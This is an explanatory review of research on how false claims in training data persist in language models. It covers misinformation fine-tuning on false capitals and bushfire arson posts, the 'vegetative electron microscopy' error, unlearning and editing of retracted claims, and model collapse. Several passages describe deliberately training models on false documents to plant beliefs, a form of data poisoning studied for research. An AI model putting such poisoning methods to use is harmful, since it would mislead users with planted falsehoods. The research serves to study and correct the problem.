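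The documents with warnings resemble a retracted paper with a notice on its first page, or a news article with an editor's note above an uncorrected error. A fact-check argues against the claim throughout, so it gives the model more true text to learn from. This fits the earlier finding that leading models rejected state-sponsored fabrications more often when a fact-checker had debunked them.

A correction that only denies a claim may also be hard for a model to use. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary version correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated version 37 to 71 percent of the time, and more often when it was more confident. The study put unusual questions to models that were already trained, so it is only weak evidence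 about what models learn from a sentence like "the mayor did not say this".

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes deliberately including fact-checked false claims as 5 to 10 percent of the fine-tuning text, with each claim marked as false and paired with the correct information. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that the label alone would do little to stop a model from learning a plausible claim as true, so the method would depend heavily on the correct information.

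Training on false documents can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found this when they fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model, each on documents about one false fact. The copies' scores on standard tests barely changed. A model with this weakness might be more likely to accept an invented book or expert as real.

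### From a false answer to a wrong decision

In most tests of false training data, researchers ask the model about the false claim directly. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, also tested whether the claim affected later decisions. They trained eight models on false statements about capitals, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. They trained control copies on matching true statements.

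In the direct test, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases. The test compares only two possible answers, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot would state the false capital.

The decision test was a game with eight city cards. Without seeing the cards, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the card that best fit the answers, and it could still pick the right card if any one answer was wrong. The rule picked the false capital in 2.7 to 21.3 percent of games, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than with the control copies.

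The small increase understates the damage. Accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers could point to a third city. The direct test also missed some of the harm. With 500 statements per capital, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of the 18 such games with the second-smallest model.

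Later training on the true statements restored the direct answers but not the decisions. Asking a chatbot directly about a corrected error, as Full Fact did, can therefore miss effects that would appear if the chatbot used that information in a longer task.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked the copies for summaries, opinions and public briefings.

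Models trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for the corrected posts and 1 for neutral text. The count for the false posts ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 across three training runs, so the exact rate is uncertain, but every run with false posts produced more such claims than any run without them.

Some models stopped giving the figure of 183 but still described arrests for arson. The misleading wording had this effect even when the training posts gave the correct figure of 24. An editor who corrects a number but keeps the misleading sentence around it may therefore leave much of the falsehood in the training data. The corrected posts worked far better, which suggests that rewriting a false passage is more effective than adding a note to it.

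### How close is this to ordinary training?

The falsehoods made up a much larger share of the training data in these experiments than they would in pretraining. Half of the documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiment supported the false claim. In the bushfire test, 100 false passages made up 1.76 percent of a small training set. The same share of a ten-trillion-token collection would be 176 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while a typical invented quotation might account for a few thousand.

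Fine-tuning also comes after pretraining, so in these experiments little or no later text counteracted the falsehood. In pretraining, by contrast, false text is mixed with everything else, and true text on the same subject usually outnumbers it. Earlier research that Slocum and colleagues review suggests that which of two conflicting claims a model adopts depends partly on how often each appears, and that models favour sources that look trustworthy. In Slocum and colleagues' own tests, however, changing the people and institutions named in the documents made little difference.

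In those tests, models typically began to learn false claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Most invented quotations and references would be too rare to learn if pretraining needed that much repetition. But many of the tested claims contradicted something the model had already learned. An invented book has no true version, so fewer copies might be enough.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

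One meaningless phrase seems to have entered models from very few documents. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them read across two columns of print and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The phrase also appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because of a separate mistake. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique.

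To see which models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, produced it consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snoswell and colleagues then compared what is publicly known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

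Few papers contained the phrase when OpenAI trained GPT-3, compared with thousands of documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. But this test was much easier for a model to fail, because a snippet from one of the original papers is a strong cue, and a model could complete it from memory even if it never used the phrase elsewhere. The test also doesn't show whether newer models still have the problem.

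By April 2025, the phrase appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar. AI writing tools may have helped it spread, but this is hard to prove. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that most of the articles found in an early search had authors from Iran, so repeated translation errors or copying could explain many of them. Retraction Watch also describes the phrase as a possible sign of a paper mill, a business that sells fake research.

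Publishers corrected the phrase slowly and inconsistently. A Russian chemist questioned its use in one paper on PubPeer in November 2022, and Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024, citing several problems. MDPI changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in another paper. Elsevier first defended the phrase in a third paper as shorthand for electron microscopy of "vegetative structures", although that paper was about cellulose from bacteria. It later issued a correction.

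Developers could filter out every page that contains the phrase, but this would also remove the articles explaining that it is nonsense. If the filter missed a copy, perhaps because of a misspelling, the model would train on the error without the correction. Outsiders can do little to help, because Common Crawl contains millions of gigabytes and most AI companies don't publish details of their training data. This error was traceable only because the phrase is so distinctive, and an invented quotation in ordinary English would be much harder to trace.

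### Removing a claim from a trained model

Developers can also try to make a finished model forget a claim, which researchers call unlearning. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this on claims from scientific papers, including 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, trained a model to stop giving the expected answers to one set, then tested it on both.

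One of their methods, gradient difference, adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

log *p*(answer to forget) − *λ* × log *p*(answer to keep)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to an answer. Training lowers it for the unwanted answers and raises it for answers that should stay, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. The table shows some results for the retracted papers when the first set of questions was used for unlearning. Lower scores mean more forgetting, except in the last column, which gives scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

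| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before unlearning | 87.9% | 84.6% | 58.8% |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 44.6% | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama, before unlearning | 84.6% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama, gradient difference | 67.9% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama, negative preference optimisation | 33.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |

Gradient difference roughly halved OLMo's score on the questions used for unlearning but had little effect on the others, so the model had mostly learned to avoid particular answers. The last method, which treats the unwanted answers as examples of what not to write, affected both sets in Llama but also lowered its MMLU score by almost 14 points. A model could sometimes guess correctly on the benchmark's true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, so a score as low as 12.8 percent may partly reflect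 avoidance too.

Perfect unlearning would stop the model from repeating the retracted claim, but it wouldn't be a correction, because the model still couldn't tell a user that the journal had retracted the claim.

Editing methods try to replace a claim rather than erase it. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, which changes the link a model has stored between two things, such as a country and its capital. It often changed one aspect of a claim but not what followed from it, and more edits didn't reliably help. Putting the new claim in the models' instructions worked better at first, but the models often abandoned it when challenged.

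Only fine-tuning on large numbers of documents made a lasting change. The same method could presumably teach a model a true fact in place of a false one. Slocum and colleagues estimated that generating 40,000 documents costs about $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper model. A company could easily afford that to correct a chatbot that had falsely called a man a murderer. Correcting thousands of errors would be harder, because the company would first have to find each one, and would have to check that repeated fine-tuning hadn't damaged the model in other ways.

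### Model collapse

Model collapse is a broader loss of quality in models that learn from earlier models' output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in Nature in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. Rare content tended to disappear first. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

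A small example shows how variety disappears. It follows the steps set out in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025). Draw ten numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and fit a new curve using their mean and their average squared distance from it. Then draw ten numbers from the new curve and repeat. A sample's members are on average closer to their own mean than to the true centre, so the fitted curve tends to be too narrow. With *n* numbers in each sample, the expected variance after *t* generations is:

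(1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With ten numbers, it falls to 35 percent of the original after ten generations and 12 percent after twenty. Larger samples slow the loss but don't stop it. With 1,000 numbers, 98 percent remains after twenty generations.

Fresh real data stops the variance from falling to zero. If one of the ten numbers in every generation comes from the original curve, the expected variance levels off at about 64 percent of its original value.

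Developers normally keep their old data rather than train only on the latest model's output. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites 2024 work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues showing that accumulating data can have very different results from replacing it. In linear regression, a simple statistical method, replacing the data adds about the same amount of error in each generation, so the error keeps growing. If developers instead add each new batch to all the earlier ones, generation *i* adds only about 1/*i*² as much error, and the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error.

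Later work has qualified this reply. According to the same paper, a 2025 study found that even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that complete replacement leads to collapse in a model like the bell-curve example, and finds that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome. But a model that avoids total collapse may still be poor. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), output drifted away from the real data even when 10 percent of each generation's data was fresh. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites proof that training stays stable only if the share of real data is high enough.

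Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes the common worry as a decline that continues until the model is useless. Its own definition requires only that the model do significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model that kept 64 percent of the original variety might count as collapsed under the paper's definition but not under the common one.

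### One error in an otherwise good model

Research on model collapse is mostly about overall quality, so it offers little evidence on whether a particular error will survive. The closest finding, cited in *SynthSentry* (2026), is that language models trained repeatedly on AI text can stay fluent while becoming less accurate, which would make their mistakes harder to notice.

A single error can persist in a model without a general decline in its performance. In a separate test, Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on false capitals and gave it 14,042 questions from MMLU. The model scored 0.31 points lower than a copy trained on true capitals, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A developer who relied on such scores would probably miss the error.

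Model collapse could remove some errors. Suppose a false claim appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and each generation trains on 1,000 documents drawn from the previous model's output. There is a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) that the first sample won't include the claim. If it doesn't, later models can't relearn the claim from that data. An equally rare correction could disappear in the same way.

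Keeping old data, the main protection against collapse, can also preserve errors. In research on collapse, "real" data means text or images that didn't come from a model, whether or not they are accurate. Old web archives contain newspaper articles from before their corrections and papers from before their retractions, so a developer who adds each new crawl to the old ones may keep both versions. Using only the latest version of each page would include more corrections and still keep the rest of the human-written text, but errors would remain on the many pages that nobody has corrected.
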